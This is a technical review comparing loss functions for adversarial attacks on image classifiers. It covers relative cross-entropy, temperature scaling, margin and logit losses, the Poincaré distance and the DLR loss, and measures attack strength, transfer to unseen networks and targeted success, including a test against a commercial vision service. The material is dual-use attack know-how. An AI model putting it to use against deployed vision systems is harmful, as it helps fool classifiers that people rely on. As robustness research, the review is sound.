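Cutting the budget to a quarter did not change RCE's average. The ranks under the other two losses vary a good deal with the network and the settings, so 391 and 753 are not fixed properties of a loss. Ganeshan and colleagues found mean ranks of only 22 to 71 for the margin loss at 4/255, where each attack took five small steps. Both groups still found that cross-entropy pushed the true class much further down than the margin loss did on ImageNet.

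After the brightness and contrast changes, the true class stayed near the bottom under RCE. Noise undid far more of the attack, though RCE still left the true class around 201st on average. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about 25/255 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 and more than the attack could change any pixel. The average could include many images on which the true class had returned to the top few places, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many images were still misclassified.

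Once the true class ranks last, lowering its logit further can't change its rank, but it can make the result harder to undo. This may explain some of RCE's resilience.

RCE is the weakest of the three losses when strength is measured by the highest logit. In attacks on ResNet50, the highest logit averaged 14.6 under the margin loss, 16.9 under cross-entropy and 10.3 under RCE. When DenseNet121 classified the images, the averages were 21.0, 24.1 and 9.5, in the same order. RCE pushes the true class to the bottom without strongly raising any one other class, so an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer may do better with cross-entropy.

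### The temperature sweep

If RCE is cross-entropy at a very high temperature, raising the temperature should reproduce its results. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet50. The middle column in the table below is a rough calculation, not a result from their paper. It shows the share of the upward push that goes to the leading rival when its logit is 17 and the other 998 rivals' logits are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5. These assumed logits are close to what they measured after cross-entropy attacks.

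| Temperature | Leading rival's share of the push | Mean true-class rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 753 |
| 2 | 68% | 947 |
| 4 | 5% | 988 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 999.6 |
| RCE | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Doubling the temperature closes most of the gap between cross-entropy and RCE, even though the leading rival would still receive about two thirds of the push. At a temperature of 8, the two are practically the same. This is good evidence that RCE works by spreading the push, since temperature otherwise changes only the loss's numerical behaviour. An attacker can therefore get nearly the same effect from ordinary cross-entropy by dividing the logits by 8, although the temperature needed will depend on the size of a network's logits and the number of classes.

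Yang and colleagues provide some independent support. They ran ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 and recorded the average logit of the true class, which they call its fuzziness. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, temperatures above 1 lowered this average further than ordinary cross-entropy did.

The results at low temperatures are harder to interpret. The mean rank was 492 at a temperature of 1/2, 394 at 1/4, 347 at 1/8 and 77 at 1/100. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as convergence to the Carlini-Wagner loss, which has a mean rank of 55.53 in the same table. But everywhere else in their paper, the mean rank for that loss on ResNet50 with this attack and budget is 390 or 391, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

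If 390 is right, the results at 1/4 and 1/8 were already close to those of the Carlini-Wagner loss, and the drop to 77 needs another explanation, which could be rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes how standard software rounds the gradient for a dominant logit to zero, a problem called Softmax Collapse. Dividing by a temperature of 1/100 multiplies every logit by 100, so in 32-bit arithmetic this happens once the dominant logit's original lead reaches about 0.17 (16.6 after the multiplication). At an original lead of about 1.03, the whole gradient becomes zero.

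I-FGSM starts from the clean image, so an image with a zero gradient never changes and its true class stays first. If that happened on about 80% of the images and the true class ended around rank 390 on the rest, the mean rank would be close to 77. The top-1 success rate at each temperature would show whether this happened, but Zhang and colleagues report only the mean rank. The high-temperature results don't have this problem.

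### Why the logits sum to zero

The geometric argument for RCE starts from Zhang and colleagues' finding that the logits for each image add up to almost exactly zero. On ResNet50 the sum averaged 0.01, although the absolute values of the 1,000 logits added up to about 1,830. They found the same on four other ImageNet networks and on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the largest average was 0.32. The result held for both clean and attacked images, and when they changed the starting weights or gave the classes very different numbers of training images.

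They suspected that the training loss was the cause. The cross-entropy weights $P - Y$ add up to zero, so training never pushes the logits up or down as a group. To test this, they trained networks with weights of $wP - Y$. With $w = 1.1$ the sum of the logits fell without limit, with $w = 0.9$ it rose without limit, and with $w = 1$ it settled at zero. They concluded that weights adding up to zero are necessary for the effect but probably not sufficient, and left a fuller explanation to others.

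*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) considers the last layer of a network, which multiplies each feature of the image by one weight per class. Adding the same number to all the weights for one feature shifts every logit equally, so softmax gives the same probabilities and the loss doesn't change. The gradient therefore never changes the sum of those weights. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that these sums, one for each feature, are the only independent quantities that such a layer conserves when training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

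Conservation alone would keep each sum at its starting value, whatever that was. But many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Kunin and colleagues show that under weight decay of strength $\lambda$ the sum $s$ shrinks exponentially:

$$s(t) = e^{-\lambda t} s(0)$$

Their measurements on VGG-16, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, matched this formula almost perfectly. Once the sums reach zero, the logits for every image add up to zero, apart from any constant terms in the last layer, which behave in the same way. If Zhang and colleagues trained with weight decay, this would explain why the starting weights made no difference in their tests.

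The comparison between the losses doesn't depend on the logits summing to zero. In all three losses, the weights on the logits add up to zero, so an attacker who moved the logits directly would leave their sum unchanged, whatever it was. But if the logits always sum to zero, RCE simplifies to $L_{RCE} = -z_y$, and an RCE attack only lowers the true class's logit. *Logit Margin Matters* reaches a similar result for targeted attacks, also relying on the class weights adding up to roughly zero. A network trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class has no such symmetry, so there an RCE attack could differ from one that only lowers the true class's logit.

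The zero sum also undermines a rival explanation for why high temperatures help. Yang and colleagues argue that high temperatures keep the attack's direction steadier from step to step, but their proof assumes that the gradients of the different logits are at right angles to one another. That is impossible if the logits always sum to zero, because each gradient is then minus the sum of all the others. Even under their assumption, the proof shows only that the angle between two steps cannot exceed a certain limit, and for 1,000 classes that limit is about 173 degrees or more, out of a possible 180. Steadier steps may still help, but this proof gives little reason to think so.

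### Logits that can't move freely

A more serious weakness is that the attacker changes pixels, not logits. Zhang and colleagues admit this, and they also assume that all the other classes are equally different from the true class. Real classes aren't. For example, most changes that lower husky's logit will also lower malamute's.

The closest rival in logits may not even be the easiest to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that for a linear classifier, the distance to class $k$'s boundary is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients:

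$$d_k = \frac{|m_k|}{\|\nabla_x m_k\|_2}$$

In the two-pixel example from the section on the Carlini-Wagner loss, malamute is one logit behind husky and wolf is three behind. Raising either pixel by one unit adds 0.5 to malamute's margin. For wolf's margin, raising the first pixel by one unit adds 6, and raising the second subtracts 1.5. By this formula, malamute's boundary is 1.41 units away and wolf's is 0.49. The margin loss initially pushes the image toward malamute, even though wolf's boundary is closer in pixel space.

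The same example shows that RCE can fail to push the true class to the bottom rank. With these three classes, RCE adds the two margins together, so the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Each step of 0.2 adds 1.5 to wolf's margin and nothing to malamute's. Wolf ties with husky after two steps and leads after three, one step earlier than under the margin loss. But malamute stays one logit behind husky however long the attack runs, so husky never falls below second place. Raising both pixels for six steps would have put husky last.

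RCE can also miss the label change altogether. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) describes a classifier with one input number and three classes, in which one rival can never overtake the true class within the budget. Suppose that the attacker can change the input by $\delta$, between −1 and 1, and that the two margins are

$$m_1 = -5 + 3\delta, \qquad m_2 = -1 - 2\delta$$

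The second rival becomes the top class once $\delta$ drops below −0.5, and both the margin loss and cross-entropy lower $\delta$. The sum of the margins is $-6 + \delta$, so RCE raises $\delta$ instead. It ends at $\delta = 1$ with margins of −2 and −3, and the network still classifies the input correctly. Because its weights never change, RCE keeps favoring the rival that cannot win.

These small examples don't show that such failures are common. On ResNet50 and DenseNet121, RCE put the true class last on nearly every image, which is far stronger evidence than the free-logit argument or the counterexamples. A large image has many thousands of pixel values to change, so an attack on an undefended network has many ways to lower one logit.

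### The slower start and defended networks

Zhang and colleagues compared RCE with cross-entropy at each iteration and found that RCE lagged in the earliest ones, especially in top-1 success. They attribute the delay to RCE's constant weights, which don't depend on where the image is relative to the decision boundaries. A cross-entropy attack puts more weight on rival classes that are close to overtaking the true class, while RCE weights all rivals equally. The worked example predicts this kind of delay.

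After 20 iterations, attacks using either loss had fooled the network on every image, so the delay did not affect the final success rates. It would matter more to an attacker who could run only a few iterations.

It could also matter on networks trained to resist attacks. All of Zhang and colleagues' white-box results come from undefended networks, where changing the label takes only a small part of the budget and the rest can go towards lowering the true class. On a defended network, the budget may barely be enough to raise one other class above the true class. Spreading the push over hundreds of classes could then leave the label unchanged, as in the example with two margins.

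Few tests address this. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compares several losses on 29 of the most robust published networks, including cross-entropy, the margin loss and MIFPE, but not RCE. It measures robust accuracy, which wouldn't show how far the true class fell even if RCE were included. Zhang and colleagues also tested RCE on networks that the attacker couldn't inspect and in targeted attacks, where speed and strength trade off differently.

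## Whether stronger attacks transfer to other models

An attacker who can't inspect a victim model computes the attack on a surrogate and hopes that it also fools the victim. Pushing the true class to the bottom of the surrogate's ranking helps only if the victim also ranks that class lower. In early experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that I-FGSM fooled the surrogate more often than single-step FGSM but transferred less well, and they suggested that an attack's success on the surrogate and its transferability might be inversely related. The usual explanation is that many small steps overfit the image to quirks of the surrogate, much as a network that trains for too long overfits to quirks of its training images.

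### Step size and number of iterations

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the step size and the number of steps separately. Researchers usually choose the two so that the steps add up to exactly the budget. With a budget of 16/255 and steps of 1/255, they would run 16 steps, and a pixel would reach the edge of its permitted range only if every step went the same way. A pixel that goes up 12 times and down four times ends 8/255 from its original value. FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16/255, so under this convention I-FGSM usually changes the image less.

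With ResNet50 as the surrogate, running more steps of a given size improved transfer until it levelled off. Larger steps also helped, especially in short runs. Given enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. Transfer didn't eventually decline in these tests, although it should have if long runs had overfitted the surrogate.

Transfer also increased with the $L_2$ size of the change, but size can't fully explain it. FGSM moves nearly every pixel as far as the budget allows, so no other attack within the budget can make a much larger change, yet long runs of I-FGSM transferred better.

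The true class's rank on the victim models followed the same pattern. It averaged about 15th out of 1,000 after 20 steps of 1/255. With larger steps it fell to about 40th, compared with 753rd on the surrogate with cross-entropy.

The older result still appears when evaluators use the conventional settings. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many transfer attacks under the same conditions, with a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. They computed the attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other undefended networks and five defences. The table shows four of these attacks, with their success rates on the victim models averaged from the published figures.

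| | Success on the surrogate | Mean success on the 12 victims |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over nearby images | 99.6% | 48.8% |

Top-1 success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. FGSM fooled the surrogate on only half the images, but it transferred better than I-FGSM. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, who argue that I-FGSM is handicapped when its steps add up to exactly 16/255, as ten steps of 1.6/255 do. The last three attacks were almost equally successful on the surrogate, yet their success on the victims ranged from 22% to 49%.

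Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods failed to beat established baselines under equal conditions, which suggests that some earlier comparisons were unfair. They measure the misclassification rate, which doesn't show how far an attack lowers the true class.

### Untargeted attacks on other networks

To compare losses, Zhang and colleagues used both plain I-FGSM and a version with three common aids to transfer. The first is momentum, which adds each new gradient to a running total:

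$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The other two are diverse inputs, which randomly resize and pad the image before each gradient calculation, and translation invariance, which smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. All three are meant to make the attack depend less on details of the surrogate.

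The attacks used ResNet50 as the surrogate and took 20 steps of 4/255 within a budget of 16/255. This table gives the mean true-class rank on each victim model for the version with all three aids, with top-1 success in brackets.

| Victim | Carlini-Wagner margin | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 78 (98.1%) | 221 (99.3%) | 483 (99.2%) |
| VGG16 | 77 (97.4%) | 214 (98.4%) | 431 (98.5%) |
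| ResNet152 | 82 (98.2%) | 249 (99.4%) | 518 (99.0%) |
| MobileNetV2 | 85 (95.6%) | 194 (98.2%) | 366 (98.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 39 (76.8%) | 90 (82.4%) | 142 (83.0%) |

On DenseNet121, top-1 success differed by about one percentage point between the losses, but the true class's mean rank differed by a factor of six. Ordering the losses by mean rank gave the same result on every victim model. The order also held when DenseNet121 was the surrogate and ResNet50 the victim, with mean ranks of 70, 207 and 378.

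RCE's advantage over cross-entropy was larger on the victim models than on the surrogate. On the surrogate, ResNet50, the true class's mean rank was 807 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with RCE, about a quarter higher. On DenseNet121, one of the victims, RCE's mean rank was more than twice cross-entropy's. One possible reason is that RCE keeps lowering the true class's logit after the class ranks last on the surrogate, which may still push the class further down on other networks.

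A mean rank of 483 is close to what a random ordering would give. RCE also had higher top-$k$ success than the other two losses, particularly at large $k$, so a few extreme ranks don't account for its lead.

The transfer aids mattered as much as the loss. Without them, the true class's mean rank on DenseNet121 was 15 with the margin loss, 34 with cross-entropy and 72 with RCE, and top-1 success was between 75% and 77%. The margin loss with the aids lowered the true class slightly further than RCE did without them.

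Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 using I-FGSM with momentum and a ResNet50 surrogate. On all four victim models, RCE pushed the true class further down the ranking than cross-entropy did, but it caused slightly fewer misclassifications. On VGG19, the true class had a mean rank of 6.8 out of ten with RCE and 5.2 with cross-entropy, while top-1 success was 96.1% with RCE and 98.4% with cross-entropy. On the other three victims, RCE's top-1 success was 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than that of cross-entropy.

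There was no such trade-off on CIFAR-100. On VGG19, switching from cross-entropy to RCE pushed the true class further down, from a mean rank of 25 to 44, and raised top-1 success from 93.7% to 96.4%. Whether RCE lowers top-1 success seems to depend on the dataset and the networks.

### The objection that RCE overfits

Yang and colleagues argue that an attack can lower the true class's logit too far on the surrogate. The attack has to lower it enough to remove the features that identify the class. But once the logit is too low, further steps may remove features that only the surrogate relies on, and a victim model with a different design may still classify the image correctly. They argue that RCE risks lowering the logit too far.

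Their alternative adds two settings to cross-entropy. It multiplies the true class's logit by $\beta$ and then divides all the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\beta z_y / T}}{e^{\beta z_y / T} + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{z_k / T}}$$

Unlike temperature, the factor $\beta$ changes the balance between lowering the true class and raising the other classes. The true class's share of the total absolute weight is $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is one half in ordinary cross-entropy ($\beta = 1$) and two thirds when $\beta = 2$.

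Yang and colleagues compared this loss with RCE at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using six attack methods and seven combinations of surrogate and dataset. They averaged top-1 success over five victim models. The tuned loss had a higher average in all 42 cases, by 0.4 to 20.7 percentage points. Their separate results for cross-entropy let us compare all three losses for two of the methods. The table covers VMI-FGSM, which combines momentum with gradients from nearby images.

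| Dataset and surrogate | Cross-entropy | RCE | Tuned loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 77.8% | 75.8% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 86.4% | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 76.6% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 61.2% | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 65.2% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 62.5% | 60.5% | 64.8% |

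RCE did worse than plain cross-entropy in five of these seven cases. With the other method, which averages gradients over copies of the image at different pixel scales, RCE did better in six of seven. So RCE does not consistently improve top-1 success at this smaller budget. That would make sense if many attacks barely cross the victim model's decision boundary at 8/255, because RCE gives no extra weight to the wrong class closest to overtaking the true one.

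The tuned loss beat RCE, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Yang and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $T$ from the average success rates on victim models, whereas RCE has nothing to tune. Their loss also approaches RCE when $\beta = 1$ and $T$ is large, so a search over both settings was unlikely to do much worse than RCE. Choosing the settings on one group of victim models and testing them on another would make the comparison fairer.

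Their results don't fit the overfitting explanation well either. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the higher temperatures that lowered the true class's logit also improved transfer. They also blame RCE's failures on its lack of a setting that steadies the attack's direction, but their theory implies that the direction is steadiest at infinite temperature, where their loss becomes RCE. To test the overfitting explanation directly, they could group images by the true class's logit on the surrogate and check whether transfer drops for images with the lowest logits. They compared only success rates, so their results don't show whether RCE still pushed the true class further down the victims' rankings.

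### Targeted attacks and the Poincaré distance

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a particular label. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 200 steps of plain I-FGSM with cross-entropy, computed on ResNet50, made DenseNet121 predict the chosen label for only 0.5% of images. This is partly because the gradient of targeted cross-entropy shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1.

Li, Deng and colleagues connected the fading gradient to momentum in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020). Standard momentum divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the total, so a late gradient that carries little information counts as much as an early, strong one. The accumulated momentum then keeps successive steps pointing in nearly the same direction, a problem they call "noise curing". They also observed that a targeted attack can move an image towards the target class without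 moving it far from the true class.

To make the gradient grow as the attack approaches the target, they replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry. In the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, distances grow without limit towards the surface. The distance between points $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u, v) = \text{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u - v\|_2^2}{(1 - \|u\|_2^2)(1 - \|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

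Here $u$ is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The other point, $v$, is the target's one-hot vector with its 1 reduced by 0.0001, which keeps it just inside the surface. The attack minimises $d(u,v)$ and adds up the gradients without first dividing each by its size.

A second term, the triplet loss, pushes the image away from the true class:

$$L_{trip} = \max\left(0,\; D(z, t) - D(z, y) + \gamma\right), \qquad D(z, k) = 1 - \frac{|z_k|}{\|z\|_2}$$

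The total loss is $d(u,v) + 0.01\, L_{trip}$, with $\gamma = 0.007$.

Li and colleagues computed attacks on five ImageNet networks at once, with a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, and tested them on a sixth. With diverse inputs, average targeted success on the sixth network was 29.1% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with the triplet term added. Most of the gain came from the distance. With the distance alone, however, the sixth network classified more images correctly, and adding the triplet term reduced that number.

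Li and colleagues measured a mild growth in the gradient, but the geometric explanation can't account for much of it if their networks had logits similar to ResNet50's. In that explanation, the gradient grows only if $u$ gets near the surface of the ball, and dividing 1,000 logits by the sum of their absolute values makes $u$ very short. On clean images, ResNet50's logits have a standard deviation of about 2.5 and absolute values that add up to about 1,830, which puts $u$ only about 0.04 from the centre. Even a target logit of 50 would move it less than 0.01 further out.

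The triplet term also becomes zero early. If both logits are positive and the spread of logits is the same, this happens once the target's logit exceeds the true class's by about 0.5. The term can help the target overtake the true class, but once it is zero, it doesn't push the true class further down.

### Raising only the target's logit

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, proposed a much simpler loss for the attack to minimise:

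$$L_{logit} = -z_t$$

Its weight on the target's logit is always −1, however confident the network is, and its weight on every other logit is zero. They also argued that researchers had stopped targeted attacks too soon, usually after 20 steps or fewer. The table below gives their success rates on DenseNet121 for attacks computed on ResNet50 with all three transfer aids and a budget of 16/255.

| | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
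|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré distance and triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps, attacks using the logit loss and cross-entropy transfer almost equally well, but after 300 steps, the logit loss has a transfer success rate 30 percentage points higher.

Which method transfers better can also depend on the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues attacked several networks at once and tested the images on another network with a similar design. After 20 steps, the Poincaré method succeeded more often than cross-entropy (56.8% to 51.6%), but after 100 steps it succeeded less often (84.4% to 87.7%). They suspect that the Poincaré method's growing gradients make the attack overshoot.

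Tests with random targets don't show how results depend on the target's rank on the clean image, which Zhao and colleagues varied. When the target started second, cross-entropy reached it on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. When it started last, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. Cross-entropy had an advantage only when the target was already close, which resembles its tendency toward nearby classes in untargeted attacks. But *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test and found cross-entropy behind even for second-ranked targets, 77.4% to 83.7%, so that advantage may depend on details of the setup. In both papers, cross-entropy fell far behind on distant targets.

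### Calibrated logits

*Logit Margin Matters* tracked the target's lead over the other classes during attacks on ResNet50. Under cross-entropy, the lead grew quickly and then levelled off at around 10 logits, after which the target's logit and the others fell together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing. Three modifications aim to produce the same steady growth:

- Temperature calibration divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before computing cross-entropy.
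- Margin calibration divides them by the current gap between the two highest logits, as MIFPE does.
- Angle calibration drops cross-entropy and minimises the angle between the image's features and the target's weights in the last layer.

Because margin calibration keeps the top two logits exactly 1 apart, the target's probability stays below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and the gradient can't fade.

Targeted attacks crafted on ResNet50 for 300 steps succeeded on DenseNet121 71.8% of the time with the logit loss, 77.8% with temperature calibration ($T = 5$), 77.2% with angle calibration and 76.5% with margin calibration. Combining $T = 5$ with angle calibration raised success to 82.4%.

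Temperature had the following effect on its own:

| Temperature | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 42.7% |
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 5 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 20 | 74.3% |
| 100 | 72.3% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% |

Targeted transfer success peaks at a moderate temperature. At high temperatures, cross-entropy approaches the logit loss, and success settles near the level that loss achieves. In untargeted attacks on a known network, however, the true class kept falling as the temperature rose. A moderate temperature may work better for targeted transfer because it still pushes somewhat harder against the classes closest to overtaking the target.

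The best setting depends on the surrogate. With VGG16 as the surrogate, margin calibration reached 14.5% on DenseNet121, slightly above the logit loss at 13.9%, but $T = 5$ reached only 7.8% and angle calibration 0.5%. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, treats the need to choose a calibration for each new surrogate as a weakness of the earlier work. It proposes a different normalisation of the logits, which also beat the logit loss.

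### RCE in targeted attacks

To use RCE with a target, the attacker minimises the relative cross-entropy of $t$ instead of maximising that of $y$. In logits, this is

$$L_{RCE}(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_t$$

The first term is the average logit. If a network's logits always sum to zero, this term and its gradient are zero, so RCE reduces to the logit loss, $-z_t$. The two losses then produce the same attack, although they were derived from different arguments.

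The published results fit this closely. The table compares the success of targeted attacks transferred from ResNet50 in two independent sets of experiments, both with all three transfer aids and a budget of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 steps, and Zhao and colleagues ran 300 smaller steps.

| Loss and experiment | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Zhang and colleagues | 38.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
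| Cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Poincaré and triplet, Zhang and colleagues | 55.3% | 37.2% | 6.7% |
| Poincaré and triplet, Zhao and colleagues | 54.7% | 34.4% | 5.9% |
| RCE, Zhang and colleagues | 70.2% | 59.8% | 9.3% |
| Logit loss, Zhao and colleagues | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

The target's mean rank on DenseNet121 was 22 under cross-entropy, 14 under the Poincaré method and 4.5 under RCE. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet50 and DenseNet121 together, RCE's success on VGG16 rose to 81.7%, compared with 54.9% for cross-entropy and 48.7% for the Poincaré method. With an adversarially trained ResNet50 as the surrogate, RCE also led on vision transformers, which have a very different design. Success on the larger transformer was 54% for RCE, 41% for cross-entropy and 37% for the Poincaré method.

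These results complicate the claim that a stronger attack on the surrogate transfers better. In the single-surrogate test, the target class's mean rank on ResNet50 was 1.00 under cross-entropy and the Poincaré method and 1.01 under RCE, which reached the target on 98.9% of images instead of 100%. RCE was very slightly the weakest attack on the surrogate by rank or success rate, yet it transferred best. In targeted attacks, the size of the target class's lead once it ranks first seems to predict transfer better than its rank.

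### Fading gradients and the choice of rivals

The fading gradient can't fully explain cross-entropy's poor targeted transfer, though most of this work attributes the problem to it. A step that uses only the gradient's sign doesn't depend on its size, and when the target class leads by 10 logits, the gradient is still too large for 32-bit rounding to erase. Fading could still slow an attack that adds up gradients without normalising them, because the large early gradients would outweigh the later ones.

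The Carlini-Wagner margin loss helps to separate the possible causes. Without a cut-off, its gradient on the logits doesn't fade, but all the downward push goes to whichever class is currently the target's strongest rival. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues included it in their targeted tests. These were the results on ResNet50, again with all three aids:

| | Targeted success | Mean rank of the target |
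|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.7% | 79 |
| Poincaré and triplet | 17.8% | 84 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 38.3% | 39 |
| RCE | 45.5% | 17 |

The margin loss more than doubled cross-entropy's success rate, although both losses concentrate on the strongest rivals. This supports the view that a gradient of constant size helps. Even with plain I-FGSM, which has no momentum, the margin loss succeeded 4.6% of the time and cross-entropy 0.9%. Rounding may partly explain that gap, since a long attack can give the target such a large lead that its probability rounds to 1.

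RCE did even better. Its gradient on the logits is also constant, so its lead over the margin loss must come from the remaining difference, which is how each loss treats the non-target classes. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the logit loss consistently did much better than the margin loss, with or without a cut-off. They suggest that suppressing other classes hinders raising the target's logit. The non-target classes with the highest logits may also differ between the surrogate and the victim, and if so, overtaking them one at a time on the surrogate would be partly wasted effort.

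### The true class in a targeted transfer attack

A stronger targeted attack doesn't necessarily do more to remove the true class. Zhao and colleagues computed targeted attacks on four networks at once and tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They checked whether the target appeared in the list and whether the true class was missing from it.

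| | Target appeared | True class was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 8% | 44% |
| Logit loss | 18% | 51% |

The logit loss put the target in the list more than twice as often as cross-entropy, but the two removed the true class equally often. The Poincaré method removed the true class least often, even though it includes a term that pushes the image away from that class. In the same kind of test, *Logit Margin Matters* reports that cross-entropy with a temperature of 5 removed the true class on 53% of images, about the same as the logit loss, while margin calibration removed it on 42%.

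## Losses for measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy, the usual score for a defended network, doesn't change if the true class falls further after losing first place. If the attack misses an adversarial version of an input within the budget, the input counts as robust, so a test can overstate robustness but never understate it. The tester therefore wants a loss that pushes as many inputs as possible across the decision boundary. Relative cross-entropy (RCE) drives the true class to the bottom of the ranking but crosses the boundary later, so it has no advantage here.

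### A high cross-entropy without an error

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that cross-entropy is the wrong loss for an attacker to maximise. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering this bound during training therefore limits the error, but raising it during an attack doesn't necessarily increase the error.

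Their example compares two possible outputs of a network with $K$ classes. In the first, all classes have nearly the same probability and the true class is slightly ahead. In the second, the true class and one rival share all the probability and the rival is slightly ahead. With ten classes and a lead of one percentage point over an even split, the figures are:

| | True class | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Largest margin | Prediction |
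|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 11% | 10% | 2.21 | −0.10 | Correct |
| Two-way race | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.04 | Wrong |

An attacker who could reach both outputs and chose the one with higher cross-entropy would miss the error. The gap widens with more classes, because the first output's cross-entropy grows roughly as $\log K$ while the second's stays near 0.7.

To add a budget to the example, suppose the attacker can change the input by a single number $\delta$ between −1 and 1. One rival has the margin $-1 - 1.2\delta$, and each of eight others has the margin $-1.2 + \delta$. At $\delta = -1$ the first rival beats the true class by 0.2, and cross-entropy is 1.13. At $\delta = 1$ every rival is still behind the true class, but cross-entropy is 2.04, its highest value within the budget. Gradient steps on cross-entropy from the clean input move toward $\delta = 1$, because the eight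 weaker rivals together get 87% of the push. Steps on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss raise the first rival's margin instead, and the attack succeeds.

Robey and colleagues prove that an adversarial example exists exactly when the largest margin over all allowed changes is positive. This follows almost directly from the definition of the margin, and it concerns the true maximum, which a gradient attack may not find. Their attack, BETA, is more likely to find it because it runs a separate attack for each rival class and keeps the best result. They report that BETA matches AutoAttack, the standard test described below, on robust CIFAR-10 networks. It used 30 iterations and a single restart, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024).

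### The difference-of-logits ratio

The sign of the Carlini-Wagner margin correctly indicates whether an input is misclassified, but the margin's size depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the classifier's decision, so they wanted a loss that also stays the same under both operations.

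The margin is a difference, so a constant cancels. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels the scale too. The gap between the top two logits won't do as the divisor, because the ratio would then equal −1 on every correctly classified image and have no gradient. Croce and Hein use the gap between the first and third:

$$L_{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

This is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR. On a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0. It rises when the runner-up's logit gets closer to the true class's, and when the third class's logit falls. On the clean husky photograph, where husky, malamute and wolf have logits of 5, 4 and 2, their weights are in the proportion −2, 3 and −1. Croce and Hein describe this as a bias towards changing the decision, since the loss is higher at points where the top two logits are nearly equal and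 the third is lower.

The bias is a drawback when the second and third classes are tied, because the weight on the true class is then zero and the attack only pushes those two classes apart.

Croce and Hein say that, after the crossing, maximising DLR lowers the true class's score compared with the others, but the formula only partly supports this. In output A, where malamute leads with 8, husky has 3 and wolf has 1, the weights are proportional to 2 for malamute, −7 for husky and 5 for wolf. Most of the upward push goes to wolf, so DLR does more to bring a second rival past husky than cross-entropy or the margin loss would. Once the true class is third, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. Only momentum or a large step can then carry the attack further. Below third place, the attack can also raise the loss by drawing the first and third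 logits together, without lowering the true class.

This plateau doesn't affect robust accuracy, since the input already counts as misclassified. It would matter to an attacker who wanted to push the true class out of the top five.

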